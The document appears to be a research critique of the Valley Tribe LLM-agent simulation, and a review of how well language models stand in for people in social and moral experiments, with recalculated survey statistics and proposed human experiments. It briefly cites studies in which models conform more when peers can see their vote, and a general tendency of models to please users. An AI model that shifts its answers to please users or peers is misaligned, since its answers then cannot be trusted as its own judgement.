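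The daily rating could also influence the score, because it comes just before followers revise their values. A follower that has just explained why it admires Yuri may raise the value it puts on sharing to match. The sample answer in the rating prompt adds to this problem, because it praises food-sharing and gives a score of 7. In the Construction game, the average rating of one chosen follower on the first day was also about 7, which Liao and colleagues attribute to the prophecy. The match may be a coincidence, but the agents could also have copied the sample. Researchers could test this by changing the sample score to 3 and leaving out the praise, and by removing the rating altogether in other runs.

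Finally, every member of a tribe runs on the same backbone model. The audit doesn't count the model as part of an agent's profile, so the Valley Tribe passes this part. But seven copies of GPT-4o might drift towards the same values without influencing each other. The reruns with MiniMax and Gemini don't rule this out because they changed the model for the whole tribe. A control run could mix all three models in one tribe. In the separate runs, selfish followers ended with much higher scores under GPT-4o than under MiniMax or Gemini. If selfish followers ended closer together in a mixed tribe, they would probably be influencing each other or responding to the same example. If each stayed near its own model's usual score, the model would be the more likely cause.

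### Goals supplied by the experimenter

Even without the hints, the agents would still have goals that someone wrote for them. Anagnou and Salge argue that in current simulations of norms, the experimenter supplies both the structure of the world and the agents' goals. In the donor game by Vallinder and Hughes, for example, the prompt tells each agent to "maximize the number of units you have after the final round", and the rules determine which actions earn units. Much older formal models had shown that payoffs like these can lead to cooperation or a shared convention. The donor game and the naming game therefore don't show which norms language models would form without such incentives.

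Laboratory games with people have the same limitation, because the experimenter sets the payoffs there too. But Anagnou and Salge point out that researchers already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models treat as important.

Anagnou and Salge use "stake" for anything an agent acts as if it cares about. A stake that comes from the prompt lasts only as long as the text is there. Other stakes come from training, and they call these "emulated" because the model reproduces a human concern without the experiences behind it. They cite an experiment by Bito and colleagues, in which models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing their peers argue for the other option. The models gave in more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret, and more often when they would go on working with those peers than when they would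 not. Five of the six models showed this social conformity.

The Valley Tribe mixes both kinds of stake. The selfish prompt makes survival and reproduction the only things that matter, and the planning prompt describes every agent as "survival-focused", including those whose moral type is to care about everyone. Selfish followers made allies while keeping their food, which is consistent with those instructions. Researchers could test what the model contributes by itself by running a tribe whose prompts describe the valley but assign no moral types and no goal of survival. They could also keep the ratings of Yuri secret in some tribes and print them in the bulletin in others, much as Bito and colleagues varied the ballot.

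Anagnou and Salge also propose three tests of whether a group has a norm:

- The members' behaviour becomes more alike.
- The pattern depends, or once depended, on the members' power to reward or penalise each other. Researchers can test this by removing that power and checking whether the pattern disappears.
- Different groups can settle on different patterns under similar conditions.

Based on the published results, the Valley Tribe at most partly passes the first test, because in the GPT-4o runs the stated values of selfish and prosocial followers converged but their food-sharing did not. Liao and colleagues did not run the second test. One way to run it would be to leave the names of those who shared or robbed out of the bulletin, so that followers could no longer easily favour generous members or avoid robbers.

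The third test looks hard for the tribe to pass, because average scores rose with all three backbone models when Yuri was consistently generous. If nearly every tribe becomes more generous, the set-up fixes the outcome, and Anagnou and Salge would call the pattern "scaffolding" rather than a norm. Yuri could still have caused the change, but the tribe would not have arrived at one of several possible moralities. Showing that a tribe can reach different moralities would take many runs from similar starting points, and some of those runs would have to settle on something other than cooperation.

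Anagnou and Salge advise researchers to measure norms by agents' actions, because an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then keep breaking it. In the valley, this means giving more weight to gifts and robberies than to the score.

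## The human survey used to validate the Valley Tribe

Liao and colleagues used an online survey to make the comparison with people that the audit's realism criterion requires. Paid participants imagined living in the valley and answered eight questions, each of which described a character's situation and offered four actions. In four of the questions, Elder Yuri leads a cooperative group, and in the other four, the tribe has just settled and has no leader. The researchers collected 230 responses and counted 215 as valid.

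With Yuri present, 62.1% of answers were cooperative, meaning that people chose to share food or form an alliance, compared with 35.7% without him. Exploitation was 10.0% with Yuri and 26.8% without him. Liao and colleagues also compared people's most popular answers with those of an AI and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, which they call moderate agreement. In the main text they conclude only that people and agents show "a degree of consistency in overall trends", but in the appendix they treat the figures as confirmation that Yuri established a powerful social norm.

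The appendix gives the percentage for every answer, so anyone can recalculate these results. Some of the mismatches described here may have explanations that Liao and colleagues didn't report.

### Eight different dilemmas

The table adds up the cooperative answers to each question. The number in brackets is how many of the four options were cooperative.

| | Character and situation | Cooperation | Exploitation | Most popular answer | AI's answer |
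|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, Yuri | Exploiter, warned once, sees Yuri's alliance growing | 54.5% (1) | 35.5% | Alliance | Alliance |
| Q2, Yuri | Yuri's ally, sees another member struggling | 76.4% (3) | Not offered | Share | Share |
| Q3, Yuri | Parent with enough food but no allies | 49.1% (2) | 4.5% | Gather | Alliance |
| Q4, Yuri | Believer in reciprocity, has just received food from Yuri | 68.2% (2) | Not offered | Alliance | Share |
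| Q5, no leader | Selfish member on the first day | 22.7% (1) | 40.9% | Exploit | Exploit |
| Q6, no leader | Believer in reciprocity on the first day | 30.0% (1) | 25.5% | Alliance | Alliance |
| Q7, no leader | Exploiter, warned repeatedly, sees others forming alliances | 39.1% (2) | 40.9% | Exploit | Exploit |
| Q8, no leader | Idealist with less health than the ally they planned to feed | 50.9% (2) | Not offered | Share | Share |

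The averages match the published ones:

with Yuri: (54.5 + 76.4 + 49.1 + 68.2) / 4 ≈ 62.1%

without Yuri: (22.7 + 30.0 + 39.1 + 50.9) / 4 ≈ 35.7%

But the two sets of questions differed in much more than Yuri's presence. Eight of the 16 options were cooperative in the questions with Yuri, compared with six of 16 in the others. People who picked options at random would therefore choose a cooperative one 50% of the time when Yuri was present and 37.5% of the time when he was absent, a gap of 12.5 points. The observed gap was 26.4 points.

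The figures for exploitation have a similar problem. Only two of the four questions with Yuri offered it, compared with three of the four without him, and the published averages count the missing options as zeros. Where people could choose exploitation, the averages were

with Yuri: (35.5 + 4.5) / 2 = 20.0%

without Yuri: (40.9 + 25.5 + 40.9) / 3 ≈ 35.8%

Exploitation was therefore 1.8 times as common without Yuri, rather than the 2.7 times calculated from the published averages. Even this comparison is uneven, because the 4.5% comes from a parent who has enough food and cares most about a child's safety.

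The characters differ too. Two of the four in the leaderless tribe are selfish, compared with one of the four in Yuri's tribe. How much the recipient needs help also varies. Q2 describes a struggling neighbour, whereas the ally in Q8 is healthier than the person deciding whether to help.

Some of the wording also encourages cooperation. The introduction to Yuri's tribe describes his group as building trust and warns that exploitation harms the valley, while the introduction to the leaderless tribe only lists the ways to survive. In Q4, the character feels "deeply moved" by Yuri's gift and realises that "real trust requires real action". A participant who then chooses to act may be following Yuri's example or choosing the ending that the wording suggests.

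### The closest pair of questions

Q1 and Q7 are the closest to a fair comparison. Both are about someone who has grown rich by exploiting the valley, has received warnings, and sees others forming alliances.

| Answer | Q1, with Yuri | Q7, without Yuri |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 35.5% | 40.9% |
| Form an alliance | 54.5% | 33.6% |
| Gather food | 8.2% | 20.0% |
| Share food | Not offered | 5.5% |
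| Do nothing | 1.8% | Not offered |

Alliances were 20.9 percentage points more common with Yuri, and exploitation was 5.4 points less common. If 110 different people answered each question, the margin of error on each difference would be about 13 points. In that case, chance is unlikely to explain the difference in alliances but could easily explain the difference in exploitation.

This is the survey's best evidence that a cooperative leader shifts what people say they would do. However, the questions don't isolate the effect of the leader's cooperation. Q7 mentions repeated warnings and offers food sharing as an alternative. Q1 also describes Yuri's alliance as gaining reputation and support, so participants may have wanted to join the winning side rather than follow a good person. Selfish followers in the simulation also seemed to respond mainly to Yuri's success.

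### Agreement with the AI

The appendix marks one answer to each question as the AI's choice but doesn't explain how Liao and colleagues obtained it. They score it with an alignment index:

index = popularity of the AI's answer / popularity of the most popular answer

For the questions with Yuri, they report 0.72. Their definition gives 1 for Q1 and Q2, where the AI chose the most popular answer, and

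Q3: 33.6 / 46.4 ≈ 0.72

Q4: 32.7 / 35.5 ≈ 0.92

The four results average about 0.91, or 0.92 if you divide the average popularities instead. The published figure matches Q3 alone, so someone may have copied that result in place of the average. Correcting the figure would make the AI look more like people.

Liao and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found "a mathematically more optimal" answer where it differed from the majority. The survey doesn't support this, because it gives no value for an alliance.

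The index can also be high when most people disagree with the AI. Without Yuri, it was a perfect 1.00, even though an average of only 35.2% of participants gave the AI's answer.

The kappa of 0.50 depends on how the answers are classified. The AI matched the most popular answer on six of the eight questions, so the observed agreement is 0.75. Treating the option letters A and B as the categories gives a chance agreement of 0.50 and

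κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

The letters have no fixed meaning, however. Option A is exploitation in Q1 and sharing in Q2, so printing the same options in a different order could change the result. If the categories are the actions themselves, chance agreement falls to about 0.30 and

κ = (0.75 − 0.297) / (1 − 0.297) ≈ 0.64

This correction also favours Liao and colleagues, but eight questions are too few to make either kappa reliable. In Q8, 29.1% chose sharing and 28.2% chose gathering, a difference of one person if 110 people answered. If one person had switched from sharing to gathering food, the kappa would have been 0.25 by letters or 0.50 by actions.

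### The number of participants

The percentages don't fit a sample of 215. In Q1, for example, 1.8% chose to do nothing, but three people out of 215 would be 1.4% and four would be 1.9%. Only four of the 32 printed percentages are possible with 215 participants.

All 32 proportions are possible with a sample of 110 people. The four answers to Q1 would then come from 39, 60, 9 and 2 people, and the counts for the other seven questions also add up to 110. The only other sample size up to 230 that fits is 220, and all 32 counts would then have to be even.

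Separate groups of 110 may have answered the two sets of questions. That would make 220 participants, which is close to 215 but doesn't match. Liao and colleagues may also have analysed only some of the valid responses. Their preprint contains the same percentages and total, so the mismatch predates the conference version.

Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, review checks for anomalies in published results, including one called GRIM that works on this principle. They stress that an anomaly alone is not enough to conclude that misconduct occurred. Here, the anomaly mainly leaves the survey's design unclear. If the same people answered all eight questions in the printed order, they read about Yuri before imagining a tribe without him, and the earlier questions could have influenced their later answers. If there were two groups, it matters whether Liao and colleagues assigned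 people to them at random. The individual responses would show the sample size and which questions each person answered.

### Imagined choices and real ones

The participants had nothing to lose by being generous. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested how much this can matter. They gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it to reduce or prevent electric shocks to someone else. The shocks were recordings, but the participants believed they were real. Another 26 people only read about the situation and said what they would do. Those with real money kept £12.52 on average, while those imagining the choice said they would keep £1.53. In a separate survey, 74% of people had predicted that others would be more protective when the choice was real.

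The two versions differed in more than the money. The real one involved 20 decisions and a video of the person being shocked, while the imagined one was a short written scenario. In a follow-up study, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that adding detail to the imagined version brought answers closer to real behaviour. Their result means that the 62.1% can't be used to estimate how often people would cooperate in a valley with real stakes, although it doesn't mean that every survey exaggerates generosity by the same amount.

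If imagined generosity inflated cooperation equally with and without Yuri, the difference between the conditions would not change. But a generous leader may make it especially easy to give the admirable answer when nothing is at stake.

The survey also gave participants a character to play. In Q1, for example, "you" believe in "personal benefit above all". The answers therefore show what people think such a character would do, which may differ from what they would do themselves. The agents had much the same task. Their answers could match the participants' because both reflect similar stories about selfish people who learn to cooperate, even if selfish people rarely do so in real life.

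One-off answers also can't test the simulation's main results. Detecting convergence requires following the same people over time, but survey participants switched to a new character with every question and never met each other. Yuri never turns selfish in the survey, so it provides no evidence about how people respond when a role model does. Warlord Korg doesn't appear, so the survey can't show whether rival leaders divide a group or make everyone less cooperative.

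### A matched experiment with people

A closer test would have people live in a version of the valley for a month. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) showed that an experiment this long is practical. Its 286 participants took the human test of social value orientation on the first day, then made one paid decision a day for 28 days. In groups of six, each person received 100 points and could contribute some of them to prevent a shared loss. The researchers changed the risk of that loss after 14 rounds, just as the program changes Yuri on day 15.

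Szekely and colleagues also measured norms separately from behaviour. Every day, participants estimated how much others would contribute and how much others thought people should contribute, and they earned money for accurate estimates. On some days, they also said how much they would give under different combinations of these expectations, with money at stake. They offered 33.9 points on average if most of the group gave little and approved of giving little. The average rose to 43.6 if only the group's giving was high, 48.7 if only its standards were high, and 51.7 if both were. The Valley Tribe survey measured neither kind of expectation, so its results can't show whether Yuri created a norm or just made an alliance look useful.

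A matched experiment could place seven participants and one instructed player in each group. Participants would play as themselves, with their orientation measured beforehand instead of assigned. Every group would have the same actions and payoffs each day, and food would be worth money. The experimenters would tell everyone that some players might have instructions, then randomly assign the groups to four conditions:

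- No role model: the instructed player is rich but only gathers food, so that wealth and group size stay the same.
- Steady role model: the player shares food and forms alliances all month.
- Collapse: the player does the same for 14 days, then begins to exploit and rob.
- Rivalry: a second instructed player robs and exploits from the start, and an extra neutral player joins the groups in the other conditions to keep the numbers equal.

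The researchers would test for convergence by comparing selfish and prosocial participants at the start and end of the month, and checking whether the gap shrank more with a steady role model than without one. They would test for collapse by comparing behaviour after day 15 with behaviour in groups whose role model stayed generous. Daily private ratings of both leaders would show whether rivalry produced opposing camps. On the last day, each participant could split some money with an anonymous stranger, with no leader watching. If the steady role model's followers gave more than people from groups without one, they would probably have internalised some of the role model's generosity.

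Such an experiment would need about 50 groups per condition to detect a 12-point effect four times out of five, if results varied between groups as much as they did in Gächter and Renner's experiment. With seven participants per group, that is 350 people per condition and 1,400 in all. Detecting a larger effect would take fewer people. Starting with only two conditions, a steady role model and no role model, would halve the number of participants.

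Keeping the groups together would be harder than finding the participants. Szekely and colleagues lost 23 of their 286 participants (8%) and handled the dropouts by reshuffling the groups every day, but a tribe has to keep the same members. At the same dropout rate, about 44% of groups of seven would lose at least one person, so researchers would need to decide in advance what happens to an absent member's food and alliances.

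The agents should then play the same game, with the same instructions, payoffs and number of groups. Each agent could receive one participant's first-day answers as its profile instead of a moral type. The researchers should run the agents and publish their predictions before collecting the human data, so that they can't adjust the prompts until the results match.

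## How well language models stand in for people in moral and social experiments

Liao and colleagues compared their agents with people only through a survey about hypothetical choices. Other researchers have given language models and people the same questionnaires, paid games and group discussions, sometimes with hundreds of groups of each. In these comparisons, models are fairly good at predicting what people say about themselves and whether an experiment will raise or lower an outcome. They do worse when money is at stake and when members of a group respond to each other, and both matter in a tribe that shares scarce food.

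### Predicting individuals

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys, played five economic games for money, and repeated these tasks two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper) information about one person at a time and asked it to answer as that person.

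The survey column below shows how often the prediction matched the person's answer to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The games column shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct survey answers | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer (survey) or average choice (games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
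| Demographic facts such as age and gender | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By that measure, the best simulation scores 72.8 / 79.5 ≈ 92%. But giving everybody the most common answer already scores 59.3 / 79.5 ≈ 75% without using any information about the individual.

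In the games, which included a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma, the model predicted individual choices no better than the sample average did, even with two hours of life story. Its choices also came closer than people's to earning the most money. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' choices, it erred the other way and contributed too much. They suggest that adding a measure of social value orientation might help, because interviews may reveal what people value but not how they act when something is at stake.

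Simulations based on thin profiles also make people too much alike. When the model was given only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and matched those of a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. The spread of its answers was 70% of the human spread. Interviews and surveys raised the spread to 87% and brought the model's answers closer to the person's than to the generic simulation's. The followers in the Valley Tribe have a moral type and a goal but no life history, so their profiles are closer to the thin ones.

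### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers who study role models usually want to know how much a group changes, and a language model can predict that without predicting each person's response correctly. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 survey experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of the effects, in many cases more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so GPT-4 can't have memorized their results.

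Experiments on moral topics seem harder to predict with language models. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that language models correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 economics field experiments, but that experiments about social norms, ethnicity and ethical dilemmas could be especially difficult.

Models also tend to find effects where people show none. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a comparison by Cui and colleagues that covered 156 experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed effects are real and a model performs at both of these limits. It would find about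 16 of the real effects and about 66 that don't exist, so only

16 / (16 + 66) ≈ 20%

of its positive results would be correct. That is the same proportion as before anyone ran the simulation. Some of the human experiments may have missed real effects, which would make the models look worse than they are, but probably not by enough to rescue a model this ready to find something.

Simulations often exaggerate real effects. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both people and simulations of those people. The simulated effect sizes correlated with the real ones at 0.92, but the best-informed simulations overstated them by a median factor of 4.9. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 390 people per group. An experimenter who relied on a simulation that inflated this difference to 0.98 would recruit only about 16 per group, which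 is far too few.

The case for simulation is therefore strongest at the planning stage. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can already use simulations cautiously for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They consider the remaining problems tractable, including a lack of human diversity, a tendency to please the user, and "alienness", meaning superficially accurate results from a model that doesn't work as people do.

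### Cooperation and fairness

GPT-4o, the model behind most of the Valley Tribe results, is much more cooperative than people in some standard games. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested it on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for the 112 people in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. People's cooperation also varied with the payoffs, from 18% to 43% across six versions of the game, while GPT-4o's never fell below 94%.

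People and GPT-4o also differed in what they expected of others. People expected about 33% of other players to cooperate first, which was close to the actual rate. GPT-4o estimated 53% but cooperated almost every time, so its cooperation didn't depend on expecting others to cooperate. In the experiments on leading by example, by contrast, followers gave roughly what they expected others to give.

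Newer or more capable models don't necessarily behave more like people. When Lu and colleagues gave the same game to o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, cooperation was close to zero. Instructions didn't solve the problem either, as GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate when its prompt described it as purely self-interested. Lu and colleagues also cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which models played a game where two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money. Each player receives the amount they request, plus a bonus of 20 units if it is exactly one unit less than the other player's request. The models' choices differed substantially from people's, and neither elaborate prompts nor further training made them reliably human-like.

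Language models match people's stated intentions to help better than they match people's choices in games. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, asked 104 people and 104 agents how willing they would be to help in six situations, such as donating, volunteering and recycling. They tested five models. On a scale from 1 to 7, people averaged 4.23 and GPT-4o averaged 4.13, and the two ranked the situations similarly (r = 0.955). The other models' averages ranged from 3.76 to 4.88. However, nobody had to give anything up, and six situations are few for a correlation.

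In a second test, participants watched one player divide $30 unfairly with another and could pay to take away the first player's earnings. People punished less when the division was fairer or punishment cost more. The GPT models showed a similar pattern but punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 also punished unfairness but largely ignored the cost, while Qwen-2.5 punished little however unfair the division was. A simulated tribe of DeepSeek-V3 agents might therefore enforce a norm even when people would find it too expensive.

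### Groups of agents and groups of people

In the Wason card task, people see four cards and decide which ones they need to turn over to test a rule. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 recorded discussions of this task with agents. Each agent stood in for one participant and started with that person's answer from before the discussion, so the simulated groups began with the same disagreements as the human ones.

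The agents agreed far more often than people did. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended with a unanimous answer. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figure was 85.2% in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this subset after seeing the results, because silent participants had made the planned comparison misleading. The planned comparison showed an even larger gap.

Shao also hid the other members' messages from each agent. In chat mode, unanimity fell from 87% to 31%, so discussion produced most of the agreement. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, so nearly all the agents would have reached the same answer alone. Someone who saw only the final answers might have credited both results to social influence. Agreement also didn't indicate accuracy. When the cards had ordinary words such as "maple" and "lantern" instead of the usual letters and numbers,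 groups in reasoning mode were still almost always unanimous, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

A simulation can also match the average behaviour of a large group without reproducing how its individual members behave. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, recreated an experiment in which hundreds of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine open models, then used the one that came closest to the human averages, a version of Llama 4. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference.

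Individual agents were much more alike than people, though. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points between individuals. Agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of only 6.9 points. Among agents that had just defected, the relationship between their neighbours' cooperation and their own next choice was also the reverse of the one found in people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made one player in five choose at random, which brought some of the results closer to the human data but didn't correct how agents reacted to their neighbours. A generous player placed in this network could therefore affect the agents around it quite differently from how it would affect people, even though the group averages look similar.

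Groups can also reach similar levels of cooperation by different means. *Corrupted by Reasoning* compares agents with people in a public goods game where players can punish or reward each other. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and people contributed 18.3. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished. If rewards became scarce, the agents and people might no longer contribute similar amounts.

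*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that groups with few or many AI agents can reach similar levels of agreement but settle on different kinds of description. Players repeatedly met in random pairs and described the same abstract shape until they gradually converged on a shared description. The final descriptions were about equally similar when agents made up 12.5% of the players and when they made up 75%. In the mostly human condition, about 80% of the expressions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit. In the mostly agent condition, only 5% did, and players listed triangles and squares instead. When agents made up a third or half of the players, the descriptions were less similar than among people alone. The 12.5% condition had only about 24 players, three of them agents, so differences between conditions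 may partly reflect the particular people who took part. The experiment also had no group made up entirely of agents.

The largest of these comparisons is more favourable. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 771 human groups that had discussed foreign-policy decisions. Some groups were made up of equals, while in others a leader decided after hearing advice. The three tasks were each designed to produce a known bias, such as people's tendency to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. The GPT-4o groups shifted in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in nine, so the result is encouraging but not strong on its own.

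The agents did not predict which people the treatments would affect most. Zhu and colleagues tested 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic, using individuals who decided alone. People and agents agreed in 91 combinations, but in all 91 neither showed a significant effect. The agents reproduced none of the six effects found among people and showed eleven that people did not. Testing whether selfish followers respond to a role model more than prosocial ones do also requires comparing effects across personal characteristics.

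### Why accuracy about individuals is not enough

After comparing individual answers with people's, Zhou, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o agents to simulate a whole network. They gave 20% of the agents an unfair share of a burden and let neighbours observe each other for 30 rounds. Reports of unfairness spread to most of the network and willingness to help declined, even among agents that had not been treated unfairly. The researchers had no human network to compare with the simulated one. They also asked every agent to rate the unfairness in each round, which may have encouraged the agents to look for it. The close match in the six situations is little evidence that a human network would behave the same way, because none of those answers involved reacting to a neighbour.

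Small errors in how agents react can grow over time. Suppose people in a public goods game give 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, and agents give 95%. In a single round, the simulation looks accurate to within 5 points. After ten rounds, giving among people has fallen to

0.90^10 ≈ 35%

of its starting level, while giving among agents has fallen only to

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out when researchers average over many people. But agents run by the same model often make the same mistake, so adding more agents would not correct it.

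Differences between people matter too, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with an imaginary crowd. Suppose each of ten villagers starts sharing food once enough others do. One shares unprompted, one needs to see 1 other person sharing, one needs to see 2, and so on up to 9. The first villager's example brings in the second, the two of them bring in the third, and eventually everyone shares. If a simulation gets nine villagers right but gives the one who needs 1 example a threshold of 2, only the first villager shares and the norm never forms.

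Making the villagers too similar has the same effect. They require 4.5 examples on average. If half of the simulated villagers require 4 and the other half 5, the average is still correct, but nobody shares. The narrow spread among Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' agents could therefore change whether a single role model succeeds, and researchers could not detect this from the average rate of cooperation.

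### What counts as validation

Hullman and colleagues reviewed how researchers justify using simulations in place of people. Many researchers show that a model matches people in one setting, then treat the two as interchangeable in a related setting where they have no human data. The audit's realism criterion covers only whether researchers compared their model with people. Hullman and colleagues examine what researchers can conclude from such a comparison, and they find several common kinds of evidence too weak.

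Face validity means that the results look plausible to experts or that readers can't tell the model's answers from a person's. Language models learn to produce plausible text, so they can pass this test while getting the frequency of each answer wrong. For example, an elder's simulated followers may write believable reflections even though far more of them cooperate than real people would.

Agreement with theory can count against a simulation. In many economic tasks, language models follow rational choice theory more closely than people do, so a closer fit to the theory means a worse fit to human behavior. Theories of role models raise a similar difficulty because language models are trained on text that describes them. If simulated followers behave as the motivational theory predicts, the theory may be right about people, or the language model may be reproducing the theory.

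Asking agents for their reasons may not reveal why they answered as they did. In several studies that Hullman and colleagues cite, models' explanations left out parts of the prompt that had systematically changed their answers. People's explanations of their own behaviour are also unreliable, but psychologists have decades of experience in detecting how they go wrong.

A simulation can replace people outright only if it meets two conditions. The model must not have been trained on the experiments used to test it, or its success on them will overstate how well it does on new ones. Its errors also must not distort the quantity researchers want to estimate. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the errors were related to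 the variables under study.

The same thing could happen with a role model. Suppose 70% of simulated followers cooperate when the elder is present and 50% when the elder is absent. If the language model overstates cooperation by 15 points in both conditions, the human rates are 55% and 35%, and the simulated effect of 20 points is correct. If it overstates cooperation by 15 points with the elder but only 5 without, the human rates are 55% and 45%, and the true effect is only 10 points. A language model that tends to tell stories in which good examples succeed would make this second kind of error.

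Researchers seldom test simulations on new material. Hullman and colleagues report that, of the 53 studies Anthis and colleagues collected, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions. Hullman and colleagues also found that few studies considered errors in the human results, although reproducing a result is weak evidence of a simulation's accuracy if the original experiment was too small to be reliable.

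### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

Researchers can use a biased simulation if they measure the bias. They simulate a large number of people, test a smaller number of real ones, and also simulate those same real people. The corrected estimate is

simulated rate for everyone − (simulated rate for the people tested − their actual rate)

Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated people cooperate. The researchers also test 100 real people, of whom 54 cooperate. The simulations of these 100 people predicted that 69 would. The model has therefore overstated cooperation by 15 points, and the corrected estimate is

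70% − (69% − 54%) = 55%

The correction doesn't require the model to be accurate, but it does rest on other assumptions:

- The 100 people are a random sample of the population that the simulation describes, or the researchers can weight them to match it.
- The people and the simulations faced the same situation, and the researchers measured cooperation in the same way. A 15-point error in an anonymous game can't correct a simulation of a tribe with an elder.
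- The model was not trained on these people's answers. Otherwise its error would look smaller in the sample than it is elsewhere.
- The sample is large enough to estimate the error reliably.

The last assumption limits how much the simulation can contribute. With 100 people and no simulation, the estimate would be 54% with a margin of error of about 9.8 points. Suppose the model is right about 75 of them, wrongly predicts that 20 will cooperate, and wrongly predicts that 5 won't. The full correction then has a margin of about 9.4 points, so adding 10,000 simulated people hardly narrows it.

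A weighted version does better, because it relies on the simulation only as far as the simulation is informative:

human rate − weight × (simulated rate for the people tested − simulated rate for everyone)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and 0 ignores the simulation. In this example, the best weight is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of about 54.5% with a margin of about 8.4 points, as precise as testing 135 people.

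Real gains have been smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with individuals, the best weights were typically only 0.11 or 0.12. When they used a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.085 with the simulation and 0.086 without it. They also tried samples that overrepresented some kinds of people, where simulated people might fill the gaps. The simulation brought these estimates closer to the truth in 40.7% of trials and increased the average error.

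Hullman and colleagues therefore ask whether the people tested to measure the model's error would have been enough for the study by themselves. Even a small gain from adding the model may be worthwhile when each participant is very expensive, as in a month-long experiment with whole groups.

### Groups as the unit of comparison

Researchers need a sample of human groups to correct a claim about collective morality, because testing people one at a time can't show whether a norm forms, splits the group or outlasts the role model. The formula stays the same, but each observation is now a group. Suppose generosity survives the elder's departure in 70% of simulated tribes. The researchers then observe 40 human groups and simulate each of them. Generosity survives in 28 of the simulated groups (70%) and 22 of the human groups (55%). The overstatement is again 15 points, and subtracting it from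 the original 70% again gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

The human result has a margin of error of about 15 points because it rests on 40 observations, one for each group of seven. Counting all 280 people separately would give a margin of about 6 points, but that would be too small because the members of a group are no more independent of each other than the followers in a single run of the Valley Tribe.

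Zhu and colleagues paired human and simulated groups in this way, and the correction brought the simulated effects closer to the human ones. However, their test of whether the simulation improved on human data alone covered only individuals, not groups. Their groups also discussed each decision only once, so members had little time to form a norm of their own.
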